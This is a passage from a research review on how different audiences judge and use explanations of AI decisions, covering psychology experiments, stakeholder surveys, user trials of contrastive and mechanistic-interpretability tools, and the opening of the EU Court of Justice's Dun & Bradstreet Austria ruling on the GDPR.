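| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 |
| A causes C | 2.71 |

A second experiment without the one-step explanations produced the same ranking. The studies were small, with about 50 people each, and even the chains, which were rated highest, scored only a little above the middle of the scale. Nobody could have known how a Zindo works, so participants must have been judging the form of the explanation. They rated an explanation as more complete when it had an intermediate step and less complete when two causes acted separately.

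This is a problem for mechanistic descriptions, because networks often do things in parallel. The short account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" is a chain that ends with the name mover heads. A longer account adds the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Readers may well find the short account more complete, although the longer one contains more of the mechanism.

An intermediate step can even make an explanation seem more likely to be true. Korman and Khemlani mention an experiment in which people thought it more probable that a package "went astray because it had the wrong address" than that it "went astray". The first can't be more probable than the second, because every package that goes astray due to a wrong address is also a package that goes astray.

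### The appeal of lower-level detail

The clearest evidence that an explanation can satisfy people without helping them comes from research on neuroscience explanations. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and others gave people explanations of psychological findings. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each also contained neuroscience that added nothing.

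*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) gives an example of padding an explanation with neuroscience. The padded version replaces "how people process faces" with how the brain's fusiform face area responds to faces. Participants could usually tell that the bad explanations were worse, but the neuroscience still made explanations more satisfying, and the effect was largest for the bad ones. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true*, only people with advanced training in cognitive science were unaffected. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later experiment in which experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse, while other people gave higher ratings to explanations that contained it.

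*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reports an experiment in which a brain image had no effect beyond that of the words. The effect also seems to extend beyond neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues had previously added irrelevant language from a more basic science to explanations in six fields, such as chemistry to an explanation in biology, and people rated the padded versions higher across the sciences. The effect was somewhat stronger for psychology explanations padded with neuroscience.

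In the 2018 study, however, 82 participants chose the methods that scientists should use to investigate various phenomena. They generally preferred methods from the same science as the phenomenon or the one just below it, rather than reducing everything to physics. By analogy, a user might be impressed by talk of a network's features but bored by its transistors.

The strength of the effect remains uncertain. In *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) failed to reproduce the general preference for lower-level jargon in three preregistered studies. For neuroscience, the many experiments since 2008 point to a small effect, which is larger when researchers ask people whether they are satisfied than whether they are convinced.

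None of these experiments used descriptions of neural networks, but such descriptions could have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and its developer tells the user that it refused because its "refusal feature" was active. Unless the developer can also say what activated the feature, the user has learned little more than that something in the chatbot made it refuse, even though the explanation sounds like a discovery about the machinery. The same explanation would be useful to an engineer who can turn the feature down.

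The explanation could be perfectly faithful to the network and the user could still learn nothing from it. Asking whether she found it satisfying is not a reliable way for a developer to check whether the user learned anything, because non-specialists like her may give the highest ratings to lower-level detail that a specialist would cut.

### What the stories leave out

Participants in these experiments knew almost everything that mattered. They saw how many green balls were in the box, and the researchers told them the rules of the game. Quillien and Lucas studied only situations like this because they wanted to separate choosing a cause from discovering one. Someone who is refused a loan, however, usually knows neither the lender's rule nor how unusual her debt is. Her idea of what is normal might come from her friends, and it could lead her to choose a different cause than the lender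 would.

The experiments also supplied the alternatives, and Besch and Gerstenberg acknowledge that people might come up with other foils if they had to think of their own. They also acknowledge that a written question loses the stress that often reveals the foil in speech. In "Why did *Sally* open the window?", the stress makes it fairly clear that the foil is someone else opening it. Their participants were all in the United States, and all five scenarios concerned what people do. It is an open question whether someone who asks about an AI system thinks of it as an agent that can break rules, like Professor Smith, or as a device that can malfunction.

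The participants' answers also had no consequences for them. Morris and colleagues paid participants 35 cents for about three minutes' work, and participants did not have to act on their judgments about what caused Joe to win his dollar. A rejected applicant might care more about a cause she can change before she applies again than about the most abnormal one. Vignette studies could test this by giving participants a goal, which the ones described here did not do.

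The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that people often lack the information to check an explanation and have to judge how far to trust its source, a factor that theories of good explanation have mostly ignored. Joe's game gave participants no reason to be suspicious, but the loan applicant gets her explanation from the lender that refused her, and she may reasonably wonder whether it picked the cause least likely to make her complain.

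## Interviews and surveys: what each audience asks

Most participants in those experiments judged invented events and had nothing at stake. Other researchers have asked people what they want to know about the real AI systems they build, use, oversee or are affected by.

### Early interviews

Two studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, but later researchers still build on them. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and their colleagues at IBM about what users ask of its AI products. (Sarah Miller is the third Miller cited here.) They collected 170 questions and compared them with a list of questions that existing explanation methods could answer. The list covered 124 of them.

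Interviewees often ranked questions about a particular result highest, and these questions came up for every product. Users typically asked them when a result surprised them, so "why?" often meant "why not what I expected?" The available methods were bad at answering this. One interviewee worked on a tool that predicts clothing sales. An explanation might cite an item's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

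The answers also affected what users did next. People who managed deliveries wanted to know why a delivery would be late, because they could do nothing about the weather but could solve a smaller problem with a phone call.

Only three of the 170 questions asked what would happen if the input changed, although counterfactual explanations answer that question. Liao and colleagues suspect users might ask it more often if they knew a system could answer it. The study's main weakness is that designers, all from one company, spoke for the users.

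In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations to learn who was receiving explanations. They found that most explanations went to the engineers who built the models, for debugging. Of eight uses they list, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

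The interviewees said this was because explanations often disagreed with experts' judgment, some took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole, though some had researched such methods.

### Newer surveys

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could name several intended audiences. About 62% named machine-learning specialists, 50% named experts in other fields, and 29% named non-experts. Engineers and researchers are still the most common audience, but they dominate less than in 2019. The comparison is rough because about 70% of these respondents were academics, and they reported the audiences they intended to reach, which may differ from those they reached. About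 44% had trouble explaining the results to end users. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability.

A much larger survey, reported in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), compared 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products with it, and 56 policymakers and policy advisers. All three groups cared most about whether the output was accurate and whether the tool protected their privacy. Builders were more likely than end users to prioritize understanding how the AI works.

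The groups differed more in how well they thought current industry practices reflected their needs. Only 28% of end users answered "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. One of the largest shortfalls for end users was in information about how confident the AI is in its answer.

Some of the information that users find missing may already be in documents they don't know about. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations, compared with 73% of builders. Smith and colleagues chose the 13 features that people rated, and none described the inside of a network. We therefore can't tell from the survey how an end user would rate a circuit diagram, but users gave low priority to how the AI works, which suggests they might not rate one highly.

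For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees regarded accuracy and compliance with the rules as essential, and would see a system without them as a liability however transparent it was. But ease of understanding strongly affected whether people adopted a system and could defend its results.

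### People whom the decisions affect

For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues talked to 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each imagined voting on whether to adopt one of two systems. One was an algorithm that a company had developed for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Participants had half an hour to question a researcher before voting.

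They asked some of the questions on IBM's original list, such as what data the system had learned from. They also asked questions that were not on it: why anyone wanted to introduce the system, what would happen afterwards, who was responsible, how people could misuse it, and whether using it was right. People who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how the system worked.

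The employment algorithm used logistic regression, which is not much more complicated than the invented lender's formula. A full account of how it works would be fairly short but still wouldn't identify who was responsible for using it. However, participants were voting on a system and had not just been refused anything themselves. Someone with a rejection letter might be more interested in why they were rejected.

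### Regulators and auditors

There is much less evidence about the people who oversee AI. In Smith and colleagues' survey, policymakers rated information about training data, effects on society and independent audits more highly than the other groups did. But many people who advise on policy never enforce a rule, so their ratings may not reflect what regulators need.

Some of the evidence about auditors is second-hand. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that financial institutions must audit their models internally before using them, and that they wanted to check how small changes to the input affect the output. An unexpectedly large effect may mean the model is unstable. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) showed audit records to four e-commerce practitioners and asked what evidence they would need before acting on a finding. This sample is too small and narrow to represent auditors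 in general.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors of the leading AI companies should have access to activations and weights, and should also interview staff and executives. (What auditors have already done with internal evidence is a matter for the audit reports.)

### Naming the audience and the decision

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability researchers should say who could use their findings and for what decision. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions with some goal beyond interpretability itself. Work is more actionable if it specifies exactly what to do (concreteness) and if somebody has tested whether doing it helps (validation). They rate the early research on circuits, including Wang and colleagues' work, low on both, though they value it as groundwork.

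They also propose a table of audiences. AI developers might use an analysis of individual training examples to improve the data. Engineers who deploy a model might use explanations of its errors to fix failures in their application. Domain experts, such as doctors, might check the model's reasoning if the explanation uses terms from their field. End users might use a simple rationale to decide whether to trust an output. Policymakers and auditors might use summaries of the whole system to enforce rules.

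One objection, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to David Bau, is that nobody knows in advance which research will turn out to be useful. Bau defends research driven by curiosity, and they agree that not every project needs an immediate use. One of their own examples supports him. The discovery of induction heads, which complete pairs like "Marie Curie", influenced the design of Mamba, a later alternative to the transformer, and that use would have been hard to predict.

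The next table combines these proposals with the interviews and surveys. An asterisk marks a cell based on proposals or inference rather than on participants' answers.

| Audience | Typical question | Usual foil | Tolerable detail | Action the answer supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | Why does the model do badly on these inputs? | Good results on other inputs* | The contribution of each part of the input | Debug the model |
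| End users | Why this result, and can I rely on it? | The result they expected | Sources, a plain explanation, a level of confidence | Decide whether to act on the result |
| Decision subjects | Why use this system, and what will happen afterwards? | No such system, or a better result for them* | Everyday language* | Contest a decision* |
| Regulators | What data did the developer use, and has anyone audited the system? | A system that follows the rules* | A summary of the whole system* | Enforce the rules* |
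| Auditors | Does a small change to the input change the output too much? | An output that barely changes* | Activations and weights as well as outputs* | Approve a model for use |
| Safety researchers | Will the model behave well in situations that nobody has tested?* | Good behaviour only in tests* | Internal mechanisms* | Remove unsafe behaviour* |

The foils are the weakest part of the table because the researchers collected questions and preferences, and only the end users' foil comes from the interviews. The whole bottom row consists of proposals and inference because none of these studies questioned safety researchers as a group.

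A mechanistic description could help most with the engineers' and safety researchers' questions. The regulators' question and many of the decision subjects' questions concern what people did or intended, as does the inspector's question about the fridge alarm.

### Are these the right groups?

A person's role doesn't reliably indicate their expertise, since a regulator may be a trained statistician and an end user may be a doctor. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that labels like "model consumer" cover both a doctor and her patient, who need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Labels based on expertise aren't much better if they put everyone on one scale from novice to expert. Dhar and colleagues, who also sort people into four roles, warn that job titles can separate people who have the same goal and that a developer may temporarily act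 as an auditor.

Suresh and colleagues suggest describing what people know separately from what they want. Knowledge may be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience). It may concern machine learning, the field in which people use the model, or the wider social setting. A statistician at a regulator might know the mathematics of a credit model very well but never have lived in a neighbourhood where banks rarely lend, while a rejected applicant might have lived in one but not know the mathematics.

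People want explanations for broad goals, such as understanding the model, for narrower objectives, such as debugging it or contesting a decision, and for specific tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. An applicant, her lawyer and a campaigner who all want to contest the same refusal need much the same facts, but the lawyer may want them in a different form.

This scheme is more precise, but it comes from earlier literature. Suresh and colleagues tested it by classifying 58 papers with it. They did not test whether it leads to better explanations.

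Smith and colleagues' survey gives this some support. Participants chose the three features they would find most useful, first for a low-stakes question and then for a more serious task suited to their role. When end users were given a health question, the share who chose a statement of what the AI should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Builders, who had to choose between AI models, became more interested in things like audits and training data. Policymakers, who had to judge a chatbot's answer about policy, hardly changed their choices. Smith and colleagues think this is because the task was still much like an ordinary user's.

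That suggests that the task matters as well as the job title. But each group saw only its own serious task, so the survey can't fully separate the effects of task and job title. A better test would give every group all the tasks. Role labels are still useful for deciding who should get an answer, partly because the law gives rights to people in some roles and duties to people in others. But what a person already understands and is trying to do is a better guide to what the answer should contain.

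### What people ask for and what helps them

Even a complete list of questions would not show which answers help. About three quarters of respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44% had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

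People may also need something other than what developers expect them to ask for. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following a team in Norway that was developing an AI system to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The team first tried to explain the patterns the model had found, but could not produce explanations that satisfied clinicians. It then built an application, tried it on videos of nine infants, and asked clinicians for feedback after each one. The clinicians came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments.

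A designer of another medical tool had similarly told Liao and colleagues that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that developers discover such needs best by building prototypes and watching people use them. But only three clinicians tested the system, and they saw each prediction after deciding on the infant's further treatment. The study shows that they came to trust the graph, but not that it would improve their decisions.

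Participants in Schmude and colleagues' study became more confident after a researcher answered their questions, but they had difficulty assessing how much they had understood. Schmude and colleagues also describe an earlier project by Bertrand and others, who interviewed experts and end users about an automated financial adviser and designed explanations around what both groups wanted to know. In a large survey, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the advice did not improve people's understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice.

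## User experiments: explanations tested on non-specialists

The designers of the automated financial adviser gave people the kind of explanation users had asked for, but it didn't help them. To find out what does help, researchers have to measure what people can do after receiving an explanation. Several groups have tested contrastive explanations this way, and a few have recently begun testing tools based on mechanistic interpretability.

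### Anticipating the wrong answer

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn more from an AI system's explanation when it starts from the answer they would probably have given. AI systems usually explain a recommendation by listing the reasons in favour, which the researchers call a unilateral explanation. Such a list isn't much use to a doctor who had a different drug in mind and wants to know what is wrong with that drug.

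Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates. The unilateral explanation described how pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

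To write the second explanation, the system has to predict what a person would choose. The researchers used a formula that scores each exercise by how well it matches someone's fitness, goals and preferences. They set the formula's weights twice, once from an exercise scientist's choices and once from those of ordinary people online. The fact is the exercise that scores highest with the expert's weights, and the foil is the one that scores highest with the ordinary people's weights. If both are the same exercise, the foil is the one that scores second highest with the ordinary people's weights.

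The system then compares the two exercises under the expert's weights. These numbers are invented:

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Indoors and in a group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Resistance training | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Difference | −2 | +5 | 0 | +3 |

The explanation includes pilates' advantage for flexibility and resistance training's advantage for muscle, but leaves out the setting, which counts equally for both exercises. This is much like Lipton's rule that a contrastive explanation should cite only differences. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences and added facts a reader might need, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles. A counterfactual explanation would have changed something about Natalie instead of the exercise. For example, the system would have recommended resistance training if she didn't care about flexibility.

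Participants advised five people without help, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five without help. The last five tasks measured what they had learned. The researchers analysed 628 participants in five groups:

| Help in the middle tasks | Foil | Correct afterwards, without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | None | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | None | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | A random exercise | 41% |
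| Contrastive explanation, after the participant had answered | The participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | The predicted answer | 47% |

(The percentages allow for how well people did on the first five tasks. Guessing would give 14%.)

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the choice of foil, since a random foil was hardly better than none. However, the gap between predicted and random foils could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable suggestion for somebody like Natalie, which would narrow the gap.

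Using a participant's own answer as the foil did no better than using the predicted one, and not significantly better than a unilateral explanation, even though a person's own answer ought to be the perfect foil. People in this group also felt less competent and less free in their choices. Besch and Gerstenberg's finding that language models often guess the wrong foil is a reason to ask users what they had expected, but this trial suggests that asking has drawbacks. These may be smaller for someone like the loan applicant, who could name her foil after the decision without first committing to an answer.

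While they had AI help, people shown predicted foils chose correctly 56% of the time and people shown unilateral explanations 58%, which is not a significant difference. People without AI chose correctly 31% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right about 71% of the time so that they could see what happened when it was wrong. In those cases, both explanation groups followed its advice 58% of the time. Across all the groups with AI, 14% of answers to these questions were correct, compared with 29% among people without AI.

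The contrastive explanations therefore taught people about exercise without making them better at noticing the AI's mistakes. This may be partly because the researchers made the foil wrong whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, so participants read a comparison of two bad options. But a real system could easily do the same thing. If the lender's file gives the wrong number of years in a job, a contrastive explanation based on the file will be just as fluent as one based on the correct number.

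The researchers also removed people who scored close to chance, apparently only from the groups with AI. That could exaggerate the gains over working without AI, though it shouldn't much affect comparisons between kinds of explanation. The trial covered one task in one sitting, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Poor foils and null results

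Other trials have been less encouraging. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Such a program can easily give its true reasons because its designers wrote them down. In one example, a robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine isn't in her office. The answer to why the robot took its own card rather than a colleague's contains only two of these reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

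In 1,000 randomly generated programs, the full explanations varied greatly in length. Once a full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length however long the full one became. This brevity is an advantage, but people did not consistently appreciate it. Winikoff showed 104 people six situations involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none.

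People who read contrastive explanations trusted the two machines more (median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than people who read full explanations (3.0 and 3.17). They did not rate the explanations as significantly better, or as more often having the right amount of detail. When Winikoff later showed everyone both versions, people preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

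A badly chosen foil may account for one of the failures. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation addressed why it hadn't tossed the pancake in the air, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. It didn't tell anyone why the robot flipped the pancake then rather than later. Every reason in the explanation was true and came directly from the program's decision process, so an explanation can be completely faithful to the machine without answering the user's question.

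Contrast may also help with some tasks but not others. Winikoff cites an earlier trial with self-driving cars in which people who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who received ordinary ones, but were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Trials of counterfactual explanations have had similarly mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared single-point counterfactuals with interval ones. In our loan example, a single-point counterfactual would be that the lender would have approved the applicant with a debt of 4. An interval counterfactual would be that it would have approved her with any debt from 0 to 4. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Each person got one of these two kinds of explanation,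 a list of how important each detail of the house was, or no explanation.

People given interval explanations estimated prices significantly better than people given no explanation, but people given single-point counterfactuals did not. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, although the researchers describe the results as clear evidence that intervals are superior. They also treat better estimates as a sign of better understanding, which is doubtful because participants could see the AI's estimate and could have improved simply by staying closer to it. Participants then had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, a more direct test of understanding, and none of the explanations made a significant difference.

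Interval explanations made people more willing to let the AI decide, but only when they could see all the details of the house. Röber and colleagues also report that in earlier trials of single-point counterfactuals, people consistently said the explanations were useful or satisfying, but tests of what they could do afterwards gave mixed results on whether the explanations worked.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested explanations of AI predictions about loans, the standard example in this field. People who received counterfactual explanations understood the explanation less well than people who were told how much each part of the application mattered. They also understood the information about the AI less well than people who saw its prediction without an explanation. Six participants did describe the counterfactuals as helpful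 and easy to read. However, participants were judging other people's loans, and someone who wants to know how to get her own loan might find a counterfactual more useful.

### Non-experts inside the network

All these explanations concern inputs, outcomes or reasons that a designer had written into a program. Much less is known about whether non-specialists can use a description of what happens inside a neural network. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents the most popular teaching tool of this kind, which runs GPT-2 in a web browser and draws the path from the user's text, through the attention heads and MLPs, to the probabilities of the next word. Users can type their own text, open any step to see the mathematics and change how randomly the model picks its words. More than 490,000 people have used it.

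In a trial with 90 people who knew little about generative AI, those who used the tool answered an average of 73.3% of seven questions correctly, significantly more than those who studied the same topics from a blog post or a video. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, although they scored as low as the blog readers. One video viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details when the quiz began.

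Transformer Explainer teaches how a transformer is built, but it doesn't let users test which internal activations led to a particular answer. PatchLens, a tool by Lincroft and colleagues, makes this possible by combining activation patching with the logit lens. The logit lens translates activations into words by taking the step that turns a transformer's final activation into scores for the next word and applying it at earlier layers. This gives a rough idea of which next word the calculation is heading towards.

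PatchLens shows the results as a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the activation there. Suppose a user makes grids for two prompts that stop just before a city's name, the first about the Eiffel Tower and the second about the Colosseum. The user can drag a cell from the first grid onto the second to put that activation into the second calculation, then see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the user has in effect asked why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris", and has found an activation that can make the difference. The grid works with models much bigger than GPT-2, including one with 70 billion parameters.

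The researchers first held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used only the logit lens and had to run it in code. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate activations ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

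One student made a nice observation but was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour. Another produced so many variations of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. The students could easily ask questions and try single prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would support a general claim. Several wanted to change the activations as well as read them, which is why PatchLens includes patching. Some students, who had been the most confident at the start, left less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. The researchers regard this as a healthy correction.

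A later trial compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI, and each spent part of an hour-long session with one of the tools before answering 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The difference of −1.22 questions has a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34, so the trial doesn't show which tool taught people more, though it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 2.2 questions.

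One of the questions may have been unfair, because its answers all referred to the model's "weights", a word the PatchLens lessons didn't use. Without that question, the difference shrinks to −0.91 out of 12. Including six participants the researchers had excluded shrinks it to −0.54 out of 13. Participants score higher with Transformer Explainer in every version of the analysis, but never by enough to rule out chance.

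PatchLens had a much clearer effect on what people did. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Most prompts from the Transformer Explainer group just added words to the tool's default sentence. PatchLens users often borrowed the form of a question from the lessons and gave it new content. One lesson uses a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier to show that the model has access only to the prompt. One participant adapted this to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". PatchLens users also found their tool less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer.

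PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), although they had answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but comparing the tools by self-ratings alone would have put PatchLens slightly ahead.

One survey item is about contrastive explanation. Before and after using the tool, participants rated whether they could explain "why a language model produced a particular response rather than a different one". More people became confident that they could with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were not then asked to explain an actual response.

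That would have been a better test of PatchLens than most of the 13 questions, which cover general matters such as how much of a conversation a chatbot takes into account. It would also have been a hard test, because a single patch shows only that one activation, at one layer and position, can change the answer for one pair of prompts. A researcher learns something from a patch that has no effect, but a beginner can't tell whether the result is informative, the prompts were badly chosen or the tool is broken.

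A tool for people who design their own chatbots had similarly mixed results. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had a model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to empathy. They did the same for seven other traits, including sycophancy and toxicity. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the tool measures how far the resulting activation lies along each direction and charts the chatbot's expected personality.

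Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half of them saw the chart. Those who saw it rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, their chatbots scored about the same, and they were no more confident of predicting unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in their chatbots afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. Karny and colleagues attribute this difference to the chart, but the group that saw it started out slightly more trusting, and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups.

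The chart didn't change people's trust much, which may be fortunate because it was more accurate for some traits than others. The researchers checked the scores against instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The scores followed these levels closely for empathy and several other traits, but for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, the levels accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. A user who sees all the traits drawn the same way in one chart is likely to trust them all equally.

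### Both kinds of account for one decision

The results for contrastive explanations look better than those for mechanistic tools, but the trials measured different things. A participant in Buçinca and colleagues' trial could learn to choose exercises perfectly without knowing anything about how the recommendation system works, and a PatchLens user could answer all 13 questions correctly without getting better at making any decision. The comparison groups also differed, since PatchLens was tested against another good tool for learning about transformers, whereas most of the contrastive trials included a group with no explanation.

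Lincroft and colleagues note that research on how people use explanations had not addressed whether non-experts can use mechanistic ones productively. No published trial seems to have given the same people both a contrastive and a mechanistic explanation of one decision. The closest is probably *From Facts to Foils* (2025), in which 17 people recruited through personal contacts ranked causal and counterfactual explanations of the same confusing events in an automated home. But those explanations covered the home's automation rather than the inside of a neural network, and the study recorded only which ones people preferred.

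A direct comparison would need some care, because contrastive and mechanistic are not opposites. A patching result has a foil and also describes the inside of a network. Researchers would therefore have to vary the two things separately. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small neural network, and researchers find a group of neurons that responds to how heavy an applicant's debts are relative to her income. They could then explain one refusal in four ways:

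| | Without a foil | With a foil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the application | "We refused you because of your income, your debt and your time in the job." | "We refused you rather than sending you to a human because you owe 10 instead of 8." |
| About the network | "We refused you because the neurons that respond to heavy debts were active." | "We refused you rather than sending you to a human because those neurons reached 7 instead of 5." |

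Each participant would read one of these accounts, either of the application or of the network, and take a test. They would then read an account of the other kind and take a second test on the same refusal. The first test would show which account works best alone, and the second what the other kind adds. A control group would get no explanation.

Barez and colleagues recommend two tests that would suit this experiment. In one, people use an explanation to predict what the model will do with new inputs, and researchers compare their predictions with those of people who had no explanation. In the other, people use the explanation to propose a fix for the model's errors. For a loan decision, it would also make sense to ask participants what the applicant could change to get a different result, and to put mistakes in some of the files to see who notices.

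The choice of new applicants could decide the outcome. If they all resemble the one in the example, the explanation citing debts of 10 and 8 will probably be enough, and describing the neurons will seem a waste of time. So the researchers should train the network to have a quirk, such as ignoring debt when income is above 60. An explanation of one ordinary refusal would not reveal this, but a good description of the neurons might mention that they switch off at high incomes. A fair experiment would include this kind of behaviour, because mechanistic interpretability is supposed to be useful for finding it.

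It would also be worth including a true but useless account of some other neurons, since people might like it as much as Weisberg and colleagues' participants liked irrelevant neuroscience. If the useless account got high ratings but didn't improve anyone's predictions, the researchers would know not to rely on ratings of the other accounts.

The experiment would need about 770 people in six groups, one for each of the four accounts, one for the useless account and one for no explanation. The gap between predicted foils and unilateral explanations in the exercise trial was 0.35 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size requires about 2 × (2.8 / 0.35)² = 128 people per group. With around 30 people per group, the PatchLens trial could reliably detect only gaps about twice as large.

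Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of people who took part. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation can make sense to interpretability researchers but not to domain experts, or the reverse. Even if the description of the neurons didn't help loan applicants, the lender's engineers might still be able to use it to find the quirk, so the researchers should run the experiment separately with each group.

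## Laws and rulings: what decision subjects and regulators are owed

No one has yet run a trial to show which kind of explanation helps rejected applicants most. But European Union and United States law already sets out some of what companies that make automated decisions must tell the people they turn down and show the authorities.

### Ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how the firm had reached its result. Her dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people in her position can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

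Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Strangely, the score showed that she had very good credit. The firm argued that any further information was a trade secret.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that the firm had broken the GDPR. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new since. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her.

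The expert said CK should get the personal data behind the assessment (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

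### What the Court required

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant". The German and English words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

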